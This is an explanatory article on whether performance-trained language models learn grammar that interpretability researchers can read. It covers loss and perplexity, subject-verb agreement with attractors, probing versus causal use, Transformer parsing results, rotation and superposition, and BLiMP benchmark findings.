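# Do language models trained for performance learn grammar that interpretability researchers can read?

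## What language models are trained for, and what counts as interpretable grammar

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers build models such as GPT, Claude and Llama by adjusting many internal parameters until the predictions fit a vast collection of text, and they keep the versions that score best. These models make few grammatical mistakes, although nobody wrote a grammar into them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside the models, ask whether something like a grammar has formed there, and whether a person could find and read it. Grammar is a convenient test case because linguists had described its structure in detail long before anyone looked for it in a neural network. If researchers cannot find it there, overseeing models by examining less familiar things inside them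 is less likely to work.

### From text to hidden states

A model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. Many tokens are whole words and others are fragments. For example, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, *Language Models as Models of Language*, 2024). For simplicity, we treat every word as one token.

Nearly all current models use an architecture called the Transformer. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. These vectors are the model's hidden states. The stack usually has 12 to 96 layers or more, according to *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). In the original Transformer, each vector held 512 numbers. At the bottom of the stack, the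 word "bank" has the same vector in every sentence, apart from a marker of its position. Higher up, the vector also reflects the surrounding words, such as "pond" earlier in the sentence.

Attention is the mechanism that moves information from one token to another. Each layer contains a number of attention heads. A head scores every earlier token (and the current one) for its relevance to the current token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and computes a weighted sum:

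headᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, for all j ≤ i

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight token j receives when the head is processing token i, and vⱼ is a vector the head derives from the hidden state of token j. The sum goes into the new hidden state of token i. Every head has its own parameters, so different heads can learn to pick out different relations between words. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers, 9,216 in all.

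A left-to-right model processes each token using only the context before it, and computes the probabilities for the next token from the top-layer hidden state at the last position. BERT, a 2018 Google model used in many of the experiments on grammar, instead fills in masked words using the context on both sides.

### What the training minimises

During the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts each token of a real text from the tokens before it. The cross-entropy loss for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. Over a text of n tokens the loss is the average:

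L = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

An algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers L, and the procedure repeats over the whole collection of text. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale:

perplexity = exp(L)

In a later draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) equivalently define perplexity as the n-th root of one over the probability of the whole text. Lower is better on either scale.

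If a model gives the three tokens in "The key rusts" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average, the loss, is 1.39. The perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had spread its probability evenly over four tokens at every step. If further training raises the probability of "rusts" to 1/4, the loss falls to 1.16 and the perplexity to about 3.2. Both measures depend only on the probabilities, so they would improve by the same amount whether the model had learned a general rule about singular subjects or memorised a phrase.

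Developers compare models on benchmarks as well as loss, because perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, which makes it a poor way to compare models with different vocabularies, and because most users want answers rather than predictions. MMLU, a common benchmark, consists of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas, from law to mathematics, and models are scored on whether they pick the right letter. After pretraining, instruction tuning applies the same cross-entropy loss to a special collection of instructions and good responses. In the last stage that Jurafsky and Martin describe, people typically mark one of two continuations of a text as accepted and the other as rejected, and a reward-based algorithm trains the model to produce the accepted kind. For reasoning models, developers also reward correct final answers to problems that the model works through in writing.

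Loss, perplexity, benchmark scores and rewards are engineering metrics, which developers use to train models or choose between them. These metrics measure outputs, so two models that produce the same outputs with the same probabilities get the same scores, even if a researcher can understand the internal workings of only one.

### The key to the cabinets

One sentence will do for most of what follows:

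*The key to the cabinets rusts.*

The verb takes the singular ending because it agrees with "key", four words back, even though the plural "cabinets" is right next to it. The usual explanation is that a sentence has a structure besides its word order. A dependency tree is one way to draw that structure. Every word except one, the root, attaches to the word it depends on. In our sentence, "rusts" is the root. "Key" attaches to "rusts" as its subject, "cabinets" attaches to "key", and the small words attach to the nouns they belong to. This puts "key" one link away from the verb and "cabinets" two.

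Not every linguist would draw it this way, and some schemes make "cabinets" depend on "to" instead. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, point out that another family of theories uses nested phrases rather than links between words, and that converting one kind of description to the other usually loses information. A researcher who reports finding "the" syntactic tree in a model has therefore found a match with one theory's tree. The direct link between subject and verb is among the less disputed parts.

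Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, made subject-verb agreement a test for neural networks. They call a noun between the subject and verb an attractor when its number is the opposite of the subject's, like "cabinet" in their best-known example, "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The test needs attractors because ordinary sentences are too easy. According to *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018), 95% of the subject-verb pairs in a sample from Wikipedia had no attractor, and 0.25% had three or more. Linzen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a verb's number from only the preceding nouns, in order. It was wrong in fewer than 5% of cases. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, its error rate rose to 40% or more, depending on which nouns it received.

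Choosing the right verb in a single sentence with an attractor is not strong evidence of grammar either. The rule "agree with the first noun" works in "The key to the cabinets rusts" but fails in "In the cabinets the key rusts", where "agree with the nearest noun" works. Small words can also change which noun the verb agrees with. In one experiment, Linzen and colleagues compared openings such as "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy". The nouns and their order are the same, but the next verb has to agree with "toys" after the first opening and with "boy" after the second. Only a procedure that somehow identifies the subject gets all of these right.

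Agreement is only a sign of syntactic structure. Kulmizev and Nivre distinguish this structure from coding properties, the ways a language expresses it, such as word order, function words and endings. English shows who chased whom mainly through word order and Finnish through case endings, but the underlying relations are much the same. A model that has mastered English verb endings has therefore learned one coding property of one language.

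### Behaving grammatically, encoding grammar and using it

A model behaves grammatically on "The key to the cabinets" if it gives "rusts" a higher probability than "rust" as the next word. The benchmark BLiMP makes similar comparisons over 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. But correct choices don't show how the model made them, and Millière warns that fluent, correct text could in principle come from memorisation and shallow patterns in an enormous training set.

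One thing interpretability researchers want to know is whether a model encodes grammar, meaning that someone can recover it from the hidden states. In our sentence, the natural place to look is the hidden state at "cabinets", since a left-to-right model predicts the verb from that position. If the model works by finding the subject, attention has to carry the information that the subject is singular to that position. Researchers check for such information with a probe, a small model trained to predict a grammatical property from hidden states.

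Interpretability researchers also want the model to use the grammar it encodes, which means the encoding must causally affect the model's predictions. If the model relies on a record of the subject's number, then changing that record from singular to plural, and nothing else, should make "rust" more probable than "rusts".

A language model's hidden state can encode information that the model does not use. In the same way, the slant of the letters and the smudges in the ink on a handwritten exam can often show a practised eye that the candidate was left-handed, but the examiner marks only the answers. The mark would not change if a right-handed clerk copied the paper out word for word. Similarly, a probe may recover the grammatical number of "key" from a hidden state while the model's choice of verb depends on something else, and the probe's accuracy, however high, will not reveal this. *Probing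 for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) criticises most earlier work on number in language models on these grounds, and reserves the term "functional encodings" for those that the model does use to solve the task.

According to *Under the Hood* (2018), a model that respects subject-verb agreement needs to detect the number of the subject and of the verb, store that information across the words between them, and work out which noun goes with which verb. An experimenter can look for each of these operations separately, and a model might perform only some of them in a recognisable way.

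Finally, the grammar should sit in a part of the model small enough to inspect. Suppose the grammatical number of "key" determines the verb's form, but through tiny contributions from thousands of attention heads, none of which does anything recognisable alone. An experiment could show that the model uses grammar, but nobody could follow how. Researchers therefore search for circuits, which are small parts of a model that are sufficient to carry out a specific behaviour, such as a handful of heads that bring the subject's number to the position before the verb. How small a part must be is a matter of judgement, but one that a person can trace step by step clearly qualifies.

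### How parsers left language technology

Early language systems had readable grammar because people had written it. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU (1971) split English commands into subject, verb and object and turned them into actions in a simulated world of blocks. LUNAR, built for NASA, answered questions about Apollo 11 rock samples with a grammar in the style of the linguist Noam Chomsky. Anyone who wondered why such a program had read a sentence a certain way could look up the rule. But according to Millière, the rules took a great deal of labour to write, failed when people phrased things in unexpected ways, and handled ambiguity badly.

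Later systems learned from data but still analyzed grammar explicitly. A parser, the component that assigns a tree to a sentence, learned from sentences that linguists had annotated by hand. Engineers still chose which features it used, such as parts of speech, word endings and the shape of the tree so far. *Assessment of Pre-Trained Models Across Languages and Grammars* (2023) describes the extensive feature engineering that a competitive parser required, some of it specific to one language. Other components then used the parser's output.

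From the mid-2010s, neural networks made most of this unnecessary. In end-to-end training, a single network goes from raw text to the final result, and the training algorithm adjusts all of its parameters to improve that result. No intermediate stage has to produce a tree. Scores rose, and in 2018 researchers introduced ELMo, a method that supplies other systems with word vectors from a language model, which improved end-to-end systems by up to 25% on a range of tasks. *Syntax Helps ELMo Understand Semantics* (2018) tested whether parse trees still added anything. It found that, given the right design, they still helped systems work out who did what to whom in a sentence, even as the field was losing interest in them.

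Parsers were also still improving. *Something Old, Something New* (2021) describes one that combined a Transformer with a hand-built grammar and got almost 93% of dependencies right, far better than its predecessor from 2004. But the report acknowledges that large language models had by then largely replaced the kind of system that used a parser. *Natural Language Processing RELIES on Linguistics* (2024) observes that people could now do research in the field without traditional training in linguistics.

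Kulmizev and Nivre describe the trade-off as "accuracy at the expense of interpretability". Once engineers no longer chose the features, it became hard to tell which properties of language a network relied on. Linzen and colleagues concluded in 2016 that next-word prediction was not enough to teach agreement to the networks of the time, and recommended adding explicit grammatical supervision. The field mostly continued without that supervision, training Transformers to predict words in far more text. Millière reports that one of these models, BERT, later passed the same agreement test almost without error, even in sentences with several attractors. In a system with a parser, a developer could have pointed to the grammar responsible for correct agreement, but BERT had no such component, so researchers had to start looking for one in its hidden states.

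## Theory: what predicting the next word does and does not require

Researchers had reason to expect some grammar in BERT's hidden states before they looked. In English text, "The key to the cabinets" is followed by "rusts" and hardly ever by "rust", and the reverse is true for "The keys to the cabinets". A model that gives the two verb forms the same probabilities after both openings has a higher loss than necessary. The openings differ only in the number of the subject, so a predictor must track that number somehow to choose reliably between "rusts" and "rust".

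The formula for the loss makes this more exact. Let p stand for the true probabilities with which texts continue, and q for the model's. Over a long text the average loss approaches

L = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy, is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero only if they match in every context that occurs, so each context where the model gives the verb the wrong probability adds a little to the loss. A model with the lowest possible loss would make agreement errors exactly as often as the writers of the text do.

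Memorising phrases is not enough to predict the next word well. An n-gram model, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, has to look back at least four words to choose the verb in "The keys to the cabinet are". In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) point out that adding words between the subject and verb makes longer n-gram models fail too. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi (2024) concludes more generally that language models infer hidden structure because it helps them predict. He credits the idea to Jeffrey Elman, who showed in 1990 that a network trained to predict text could discover parts of the underlying linguistic system.

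If a left-to-right model gives different probabilities after "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets", the top-layer hidden states it computes them from must also differ. But that difference may encode only whether a singular or plural verb comes next. It does not follow that any part of the model represents a syntax tree or records that "key" is the subject. Many separate shortcuts for the common sentence patterns would bring the loss nearly as low as general grammatical rules would, so a model could learn the shortcuts instead, unless training happens to favour simpler solutions.

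### A Transformer that parses

Theorists can say more when they know the grammar that generated a text. A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) is a list of rules such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase", each with a probability. To generate a sentence, a program starts from a root symbol and applies rules at random, according to their probabilities, until only words remain. Every sentence then comes with its tree, and the correct probability for each word can be calculated.

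Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, studied the Inside-Outside algorithm, a classical method for that calculation. The inside probability α(A, i, j) is the probability that a phrase of type A expands into exactly the words from i to j. The algorithm builds it up from shorter stretches, trying every rule and every place to split:

α(A, i, j) = Σ Pr[A → B C] · α(B, i, k) · α(C, k+1, j), summed over all B, C and k

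The outside probability β(A, i, j) is the probability of generating the words outside the span, with a phrase of type A filling the span. The product of the inside and outside probabilities is the total probability, under the grammar, of all analyses in which the span forms such a phrase, for example a noun phrase over "the key to the cabinets".

Zhao and colleagues proved that for any PCFG and any maximum sentence length, some Transformer runs this algorithm. Its lower layers compute the inside probabilities, from short stretches to long ones, and its upper layers compute the outside probabilities. For a grammar drawn from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that linguists annotated with trees, the construction needs about 1,600 attention heads in each of 50 layers and hidden states of 80,000 numbers. BERT has 12 heads in each of 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers.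 A smaller version, which ignores rare phrase types and compresses the rest, needs 15 heads per layer, but its perplexity is 8.6% higher and its parsing performance drops by up to 9.45%. By the paper's formulas, a 25-word sentence would still take 51 layers.

They also proved that the algorithm achieves the lowest possible loss for filling in masked words, if the text comes from a PCFG. This follows from what an outside probability is. For a one-word gap at position i, it tells how well each category of word fits, and the grammar supplies each category's probability of producing each word:

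p(w | the other words) ∝ Σ β(A, i, i) · Pr[A → w], summed over all A

So the algorithm is sufficient for perfect prediction. The theorem does not show that it is necessary, since any other procedure that produces the same probabilities has the same loss. The theorem also does not imply that training will find the algorithm. The constructions use a modified form of attention whose weights do not have to add up to one.

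Zhao and colleagues trained BERT-type models on text generated from the English grammar. This text is grammatical but makes no sense, so a probe cannot use meaning to guess a sentence's tree. They scored probes by F1, which combines the share of true phrases a probe finds with the share of its proposed phrases that are true. A linear probe on the 12-layer model reached 71%. The Inside-Outside algorithm, given the true grammar, reached only 82% because many sentences are ambiguous. Probes at the bottom of the model, where the vectors do not yet reflect context, scored below 41%.

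Probes could also estimate the algorithm's probabilities for stretches of text. The linear probe's estimates correlated with the true values at 0.88 for two-word stretches, but only 0.51 for ten-word stretches. A small neural network did better, at 0.93 and 0.77. These figures fit approximate parsing, but they would also fit some other computation whose results resemble a parser's. Zhao and colleagues left open whether their theorem extends to left-to-right models such as GPT.

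### Harder grammars, and a model that predicts from left to right

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) ran experiments on left-to-right models but did not prove what training must produce. They considered English grammar too easy, since a model with only about 100,000 parameters could learn the Treebank version. Their own grammars are seven levels deep and produce strings of 1s, 2s and 3s, often hundreds of symbols long. The hardest have three symbols at each level below the root. A short stretch of a string could belong to many phrases, and a person with the rules at hand might still need scratch paper and half an hour to check one string.

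They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 4.9 billion tokens of these strings, with no information about the trees. After training, the models wrote valid strings most of the time. They then used a linear probe on the last layer to identify the phrase that contained each symbol, at each level of the tree. On the hardest grammar, the probe was right 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the level. With a newer method of encoding position in the model, the range was 93% to 100%. The same probe on an untrained model was right 45% to 71% of the time.

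The information about a phrase was at or next to the phrase's last symbol. In our sentence, the noun phrase "the key to the cabinets" ends at "cabinets", which is also where the model has to predict the verb.

Allen-Zhu and Li believe that the models parse by something like dynamic programming, which parses short stretches first, stores the results and combines them to parse longer stretches. Besides the probes, they cite the finding that tokens at the end of a phrase tended to attend to the end of the neighbouring phrase, which a procedure would have to do to join the two. But there are exponentially many ways to carry out such a procedure, and they consider it nearly impossible to identify the one a model follows.

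One of Allen-Zhu and Li's comparisons weakens the evidence from attention. In a variant of the model, each head averages over a fixed window of earlier tokens, regardless of what they are. The probe recovered the tree about as well from this variant, which wrote valid strings more reliably than the standard GPT-2 design. Hidden states can therefore encode the tree even when attention doesn't follow it. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained each model only once, and they chose grammars with neatly layered trees to get the clearest results.

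A model trained on masked symbols encoded the levels nearest the root less well (78% at the top level of the hardest grammar). Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it could usually fill a gap by matching patterns in the twenty or so surrounding symbols. Zhao and colleagues' theorem suggests that perfect masked prediction may require the whole tree, but a model can apparently predict almost perfectly with only part of it. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) addresses how models learn tree structure in the first place, for grammars whose trees all have the same depth.

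### What a hard agreement case is worth

Loss rewards grammar only as often as grammar makes a difference to the next token. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 20, and 1 token in 100 is a hard agreement case, in which the model gives the right verb form a probability of 0.5. With further training, that probability rises to 0.99 and nothing else changes. The loss on those tokens falls by ln(0.99/0.5), or 0.683. Averaged over all tokens, it falls by 0.00683, and the new perplexity is

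20 × exp(−0.00683) ≈ 19.86

The model has gone from guessing to near-certainty on hard cases of agreement, but its perplexity has improved by less than 1%. Raising the probability of each correct token by 0.7% would have lowered perplexity as much without any progress on agreement. If hard cases made up only 1 token in 1,000, the same progress on them would lower perplexity only to 19.99.

Most of a language model's loss depends on things other than grammar. Futrell and Mahowald list word frequency, length and plausibility, alongside grammar, among the influences on a sentence's probability. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹. It gives the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵, roughly 64 times lower, because its words are rarer. This is one reason some linguists refuse to equate grammaticality with likelihood.

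A small reward can still be enough for a model to learn from. Piantadosi notes that a typical model may train on hundreds of billions of tokens, and if 1 token in 100 were a hard case, every hundred billion tokens would contain a billion of them. The small reward is more of a problem for developers who hope to use perplexity to track progress on agreement.

### The same outputs from a rotated model

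Even a perfect score would leave open what form the grammar takes inside the model. Take a hidden state h, and suppose the next layer begins by multiplying it by a matrix of weights W. Now rotate all the hidden states with a matrix Q, and undo the rotation in the weights. Rotating a vector and then rotating it back changes nothing, so QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and

(WQᵀ)(Qh) = W(QᵀQ)h = Wh

The next layer receives the same numbers as before, so the model's outputs and all its engineering metrics are unchanged. Since there are infinitely many rotations, every model has infinitely many variants with the same scores.

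A hidden state with two numbers shows what this does to a researcher. Before the rotation, the first number is 1 if the subject is singular and −1 if it is plural. The second is 1 for past tense and −1 for present. A rotation by 45 degrees mixes them:

| Subject and tense | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singular, past | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Singular, present | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Plural, past | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
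| Plural, present | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

Researchers often call a single position in such a vector a neuron. Before the rotation, the first neuron shows grammatical number. Afterwards, it is 0 both for singular subjects in the past tense and for plural subjects in the present, so nobody could read number from it alone. But the sum of the two neurons is 1.41 for every singular subject and −1.41 for every plural one. The rotation argument therefore undermines the reading of single neurons but not the use of linear probes, which learn weighted sums like this one and work equally well on both versions.

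The freedom to rotate applies only to the hidden states that pass between layers, and even there the steps that rescale the vectors need some adjustment. Inside each layer, the model applies a nonlinear function to each number in an intermediate vector separately, for example by setting all negative numbers to zero. Rotating that vector would change the result.

Training may also favour some axes over others, although the loss does not. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on the loss, so if the starting point is rotated, the whole course of training rotates with it. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, scales the step for each parameter separately, so the choice of axes affects training. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compares the two on a small matrix-fitting problem. Rotating the starting point did not measurably change the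 solution gradient descent found, but it changed Adam's by about a third of its size.

In Transformers, Adam and similar training algorithms produce outliers, extremely large values at a few fixed positions in the hidden states. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) describes a version of Adam that works along rotated axes and almost eliminates them. According to evidence reviewed in *S2D* (2026), the outliers can disappear without loss of performance, so they seem to do little for the model. Rotating the axes made Adam perform worse in some experiments in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), but hardly affected ResNet-50, an image model. None of these findings links the axes that Adam favours to grammatical properties, and a neuron may stand out only because of the training algorithm.

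### More features than dimensions

Superposition is a model's ability to represent more features than its hidden states have dimensions, where a feature is a direction that stands for one recognisable property. Because there are then more features than axes, researchers cannot find a set of axes with one property on each, as they could if rotation were the only difficulty.

A space of 768-number vectors has at most 768 directions at right angles. If the model uses more, some must overlap. In two dimensions, for example, three features can point 120 degrees apart. When one is active at strength 1, a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, and a later step that sets negative values to zero removes this interference. When two are active at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, which is weaker but still usable. This arrangement works well if the features rarely occur together, and it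 helps a model that has to track many rare properties.

No rotation can give each of the three features its own axis, because there are only two axes. A linear probe can still point along one feature, but its output will include some interference from the others. Individual parts of the model also become harder to label. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, cites an analysis that found about 90% of the attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 responded to several unrelated properties.

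### What linguists and philosophers expect to find inside

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) describe programs like ChatGPT as "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". In their view, the programs predict without explaining, and learn humanly possible and impossible languages with equal ease. They suggest that a program might take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John will not talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. If they are right, a researcher who examines a model's internals should find surface analogies like this one instead of the rules a linguist would expect.

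Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments support half of this argument. Their models learned strings of digits that resemble no human language, so learning does not depend on anything specifically human in the grammar. But the same models encoded the strings' parse trees almost perfectly, which is hard to explain by surface analogy alone.

Futrell and Mahowald hold that language models learn non-trivial linguistic structure, and that researchers can infer a formal structure behind the behaviour of a brain or a network if they observe enough of that behaviour under careful control. They reject another sceptical view, that a network's success with language reveals nothing about language because networks can approximate anything, just as Ptolemy's epicycles, circles upon circles, could reproduce any planetary path. They also reject the opposite view, that language models have made linguistic theory obsolete.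 The rotation argument limits what researchers can infer from behaviour. They may learn which distinctions a model makes, but not where or in what form the model stores them. Futrell and Mahowald want researchers to examine internal states too, since a model can appear to have learned grammar when it is using shallow shortcuts.

The philosopher Raphaël Millière also thinks the models' engineering purpose is no reason to dismiss them. He thinks the evidence suggests that they can learn hierarchical syntax, but he calls the case for using them to test linguistic theories tentative. He gives particular weight to experiments that control a model's training data or intervene in its internal states.

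Piantadosi is confident that the structure is there, but "parameterized in a way which is unfamiliar to linguistics". He illustrates this with a physicist who does not know whether gravity weakens with distance or with distance squared, and writes a formula that covers both:

F = α · 1/r + (1 − α) · 1/r²

Fitting α to measurements decides between the theories: 1 means distance and 0 means distance squared. The physicist could also have written

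F = (α(r − 1) + 1) / log((eʳ)ʳ)

This is the same function, but it takes some work to see what α means. Piantadosi asks readers to imagine billions of parameters in place of one. He also expects syntax and meaning to share parameters, which would make it even harder to isolate a grammar.

Boleda is more hopeful that researchers can read what models learn. She argues that language models combine continuous representations with "near-discrete" ones, and that they learn the near-discrete ones because rule-like behaviour helps with language. By near-discrete she means that a small part of the network is causally involved in handling a single piece of linguistic information in a way people can interpret. One example is a neuron in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that responds to verbs in the simple past. Some grammatical neurons recur in separately trained copies of the same model. These neurons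 are evidence that training sometimes produces readable units even though the loss doesn't require them. *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026) argues for a similar reconciliation between language models and generative linguistics, the tradition that Chomsky founded.

Boleda expects to find such units mainly in grammar, where choices are often all or nothing, and less in word meaning, where differences like the one between "fast" and "swift" are gradual. Even agreement is not always clear-cut, since "a group of students" can take "is" or "are". She admits that her definition of near-discrete is fuzzy, and it allows other parts of the network to do the same job as the readable unit. A model could therefore contain a neuron for the simple past and still handle much of its past tense in ways nobody has managed to read.

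## Behavioural tests: do models prefer grammatical sentences?

There is little point in looking for grammar inside a model that does not behave grammatically. Researchers can test this behaviour without examining the model's internals, because a language model gives every sentence a probability. For a left-to-right model, the sentence's log probability, log p(s), is the sum of the token log probabilities used to compute the loss.

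### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "The key to the cabinets rusts" and "The key to the cabinets rust". The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Over N pairs, where sᵢ is the grammatical sentence and s′ᵢ the ungrammatical one, accuracy is the share of pairs the model passes:

accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[log p(sᵢ) > log p(s′ᵢ)]

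The term in the sum is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. Guessing gives 50%, so scores overstate how many pairs a model can reliably judge. A model that reliably chose the grammatical sentence in 44% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score 72%. The size of the difference doesn't affect the score, so a slight preference for "rusts" counts as much as near-certainty.

In our pair, everything before the verb is identical and cancels out, so the result depends only on the verb and the full stop. Some other pairs differ before the verb. In an example from Futrell (2026), "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" is about 3.25 times as probable as "The key to the cabinets are rusty". This ratio therefore depends partly on how often people write about one key or several, whatever the verb.

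Alex Warstadt and colleagues introduced BLiMP in 2020 to run this test on a large scale. A program produces the pairs by filling templates with words, so some of the sentences are odd. Each of BLiMP's 67 sets tests one narrow contrast, and the sets fall into 12 categories. The table gives an example from each category, with the grammatical version first. The scores come from *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), in which Wang, Qiu and colleagues tested OLMo 3 7B, a small open model from 2025. They compared the average log probability per token instead of the sum.

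| Category | Sets | Example | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 2 | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 99% |
| Irregular forms | 2 | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle | 96% |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 8 | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | 93% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 6 | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 88% |
| Ellipsis | 2 | Anne's doctor cleans one important book and Stacey cleans a few / Anne's doctor cleans one book and Stacey cleans a few important | 87% |
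| Control and raising | 5 | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping | 81% |
| Binding | 7 | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 78% |
| Filler–gap | 7 | Brett knew what / that many waiters find | 77% |
| Argument structure | 9 | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark | 73% |
| Island effects | 8 | Whose hat should Tonya wear? / Whose should Tonya wear hat? | 72% |
| NPI licensing | 7 | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 72% |
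| Quantifiers | 4 | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 64% |

Binding concerns which noun a pronoun can refer to. Negative polarity items (NPIs) are words like "ever" that need a suitable context, such as a negation. Island effects limit which part of a sentence a speaker can form a question about.

OLMo 3 scored just under 80% overall. Size made little difference among the Llama 3 models that Wang and colleagues tested. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 79% and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 78%. These are all base models, chosen because they have not gone through instruction tuning, which changes next-token probabilities.

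The highest scores are not the best evidence of syntax, because a model could earn them with simpler methods. In "Rachelle had bought that chair", "that" has to agree with the next word, "chair", so a model could get the pair right by counting two-word sequences. In "Many girls insulted themselves", "themselves" has only one noun it could refer to, so a model only has to match a plural with a plural. Matching doesn't rule out the ungrammatical "Carlos said that Lori helped himself", because "himself" agrees with "Carlos". To prefer "helped him", a model needs to use the rule that a word like "himself" normally refers to the subject of its own clause, here "Lori". OLMo 3's accuracy is 99% on anaphor agreement, which includes the "girls" sentence, and 78% on binding, which includes the "Carlos" sentence. The two categories differ in other ways too, but we would expect this drop if the model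 relies partly on matching.

### What a review of 337 articles found

One model's scores may not be typical. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed research on syntax in Transformer language models through July 2025. They found 636 candidate articles by searching Google Scholar and following the references of six earlier reviews. They kept the 337 that tested syntactic knowledge empirically, and recorded 3,074 separate results. The articles include probing and studies of internal mechanisms as well as behavioural tests.

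Twenty-five of the articles report BLiMP scores, which average 72% across models of very different sizes, some trained on little text. All but eight of the 368 scores for single categories were above the baseline, and in 7 of 11 categories the best model did at least as well as people.

The median score was above 85% for every kind of agreement but below 75% for binding, argument structure, NPIs, control and raising, quantifiers and island effects. Graichen and colleagues describe these latter categories as involving both syntax and meaning. For example, rejecting "Rose wasn't boasting Mark" requires the information that "boast" is not something one does to a person. Ellipsis also involves meaning, yet several models matched or beat people on it. The review suggests this may be because the errors in BLiMP's few ellipsis pairs are easy to spot.

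Models that did well in one category tended to do well in others. The review found an average Kendall's τ of about 0.58 between categories, where 1 means two categories rank the models identically and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. At 0.58, a model that beats another in one category also beats it in a second about 79% of the time. Quantifiers were the main exception. Graichen and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of a general syntactic ability. But a model that has seen more text has also had more chances to learn separate shortcuts for each construction, which would produce consistent rankings too.

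Models trained on more data did score higher. For a given amount of data, left-to-right models scored about 9 points lower than bidirectional ones like BERT. The review found no results for bidirectional models with more than a billion parameters or 30 billion training tokens, so we can't tell from this literature whether the gap persists in larger models.

The literature is also narrow. English is the only language in 69% of the articles, and 91% include it. BERT accounts for 30% of all results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. General claims about grammar in language models therefore rest largely on English and on one family of models, which fill in masked words. Most current models instead predict each word from the words before it.

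### Other languages

Graichen and colleagues analysed 1,557 accuracy scores from 76 studies covering 113 languages. They fitted a regression to separate the effects of the language, the phenomenon and the type of model. They ranked languages on an existing scale of digital support, meaning how many datasets and language-processing tools exist for each one. Accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher with each step up the scale.

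Models scored 11 to 12 points above average on parts of speech and agreement, and about 9 points below average on negation and argument structure. They scored 6 points below average on hierarchical structure, the category most directly about syntax trees. This category covers nested clauses and recursion, and the review suggests that it may mix very different kinds of tasks. Left-to-right and bidirectional models did not differ reliably.

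Most of the agreement scores (77%) come from MultiBLiMP, a multilingual benchmark of minimal pairs that Jumelet and colleagues released in 2025. The other studies used their own materials, and difficulty varied widely. For example, number agreement between a determiner and its noun is easy in most tests, while agreement across a long distance is hard. The gain from digital support probably reflects the amount of training text available, but languages with more support may also have better tests.

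Studies cited in the review found that models often do worse on agreement and binding when the test sentences contain rare or invented words. A rule about singular subjects should work for any singular noun, including one the model has never seen. If accuracy depends on the noun, the model has either learned something more limited than the rule or applies the rule less reliably to unfamiliar words.

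### Probability is not grammaticality

Every score so far uses probability to decide which sentence counts as the model's grammatical choice. In 1957, Chomsky objected to equating probability with grammaticality. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" was a very improbable sentence, but speakers recognise it as grammatical and its reversal as ungrammatical. He predicted that a list of word sequences ranked by how closely they approximate English statistically would have grammatical and ungrammatical ones scattered throughout.

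Common errors cause the opposite problem. Wang and colleagues adapt a pair of sentences from Levy, Kim and Fox (2025). "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this agreement mistake when a plural noun comes just before the verb. The other sentence, about a cabinet key too rusty to go into the keyhole, is grammatical, but hardly anyone would have reason to write it. A model trained to match the frequencies of real text ought to assign the first sentence a higher probability.

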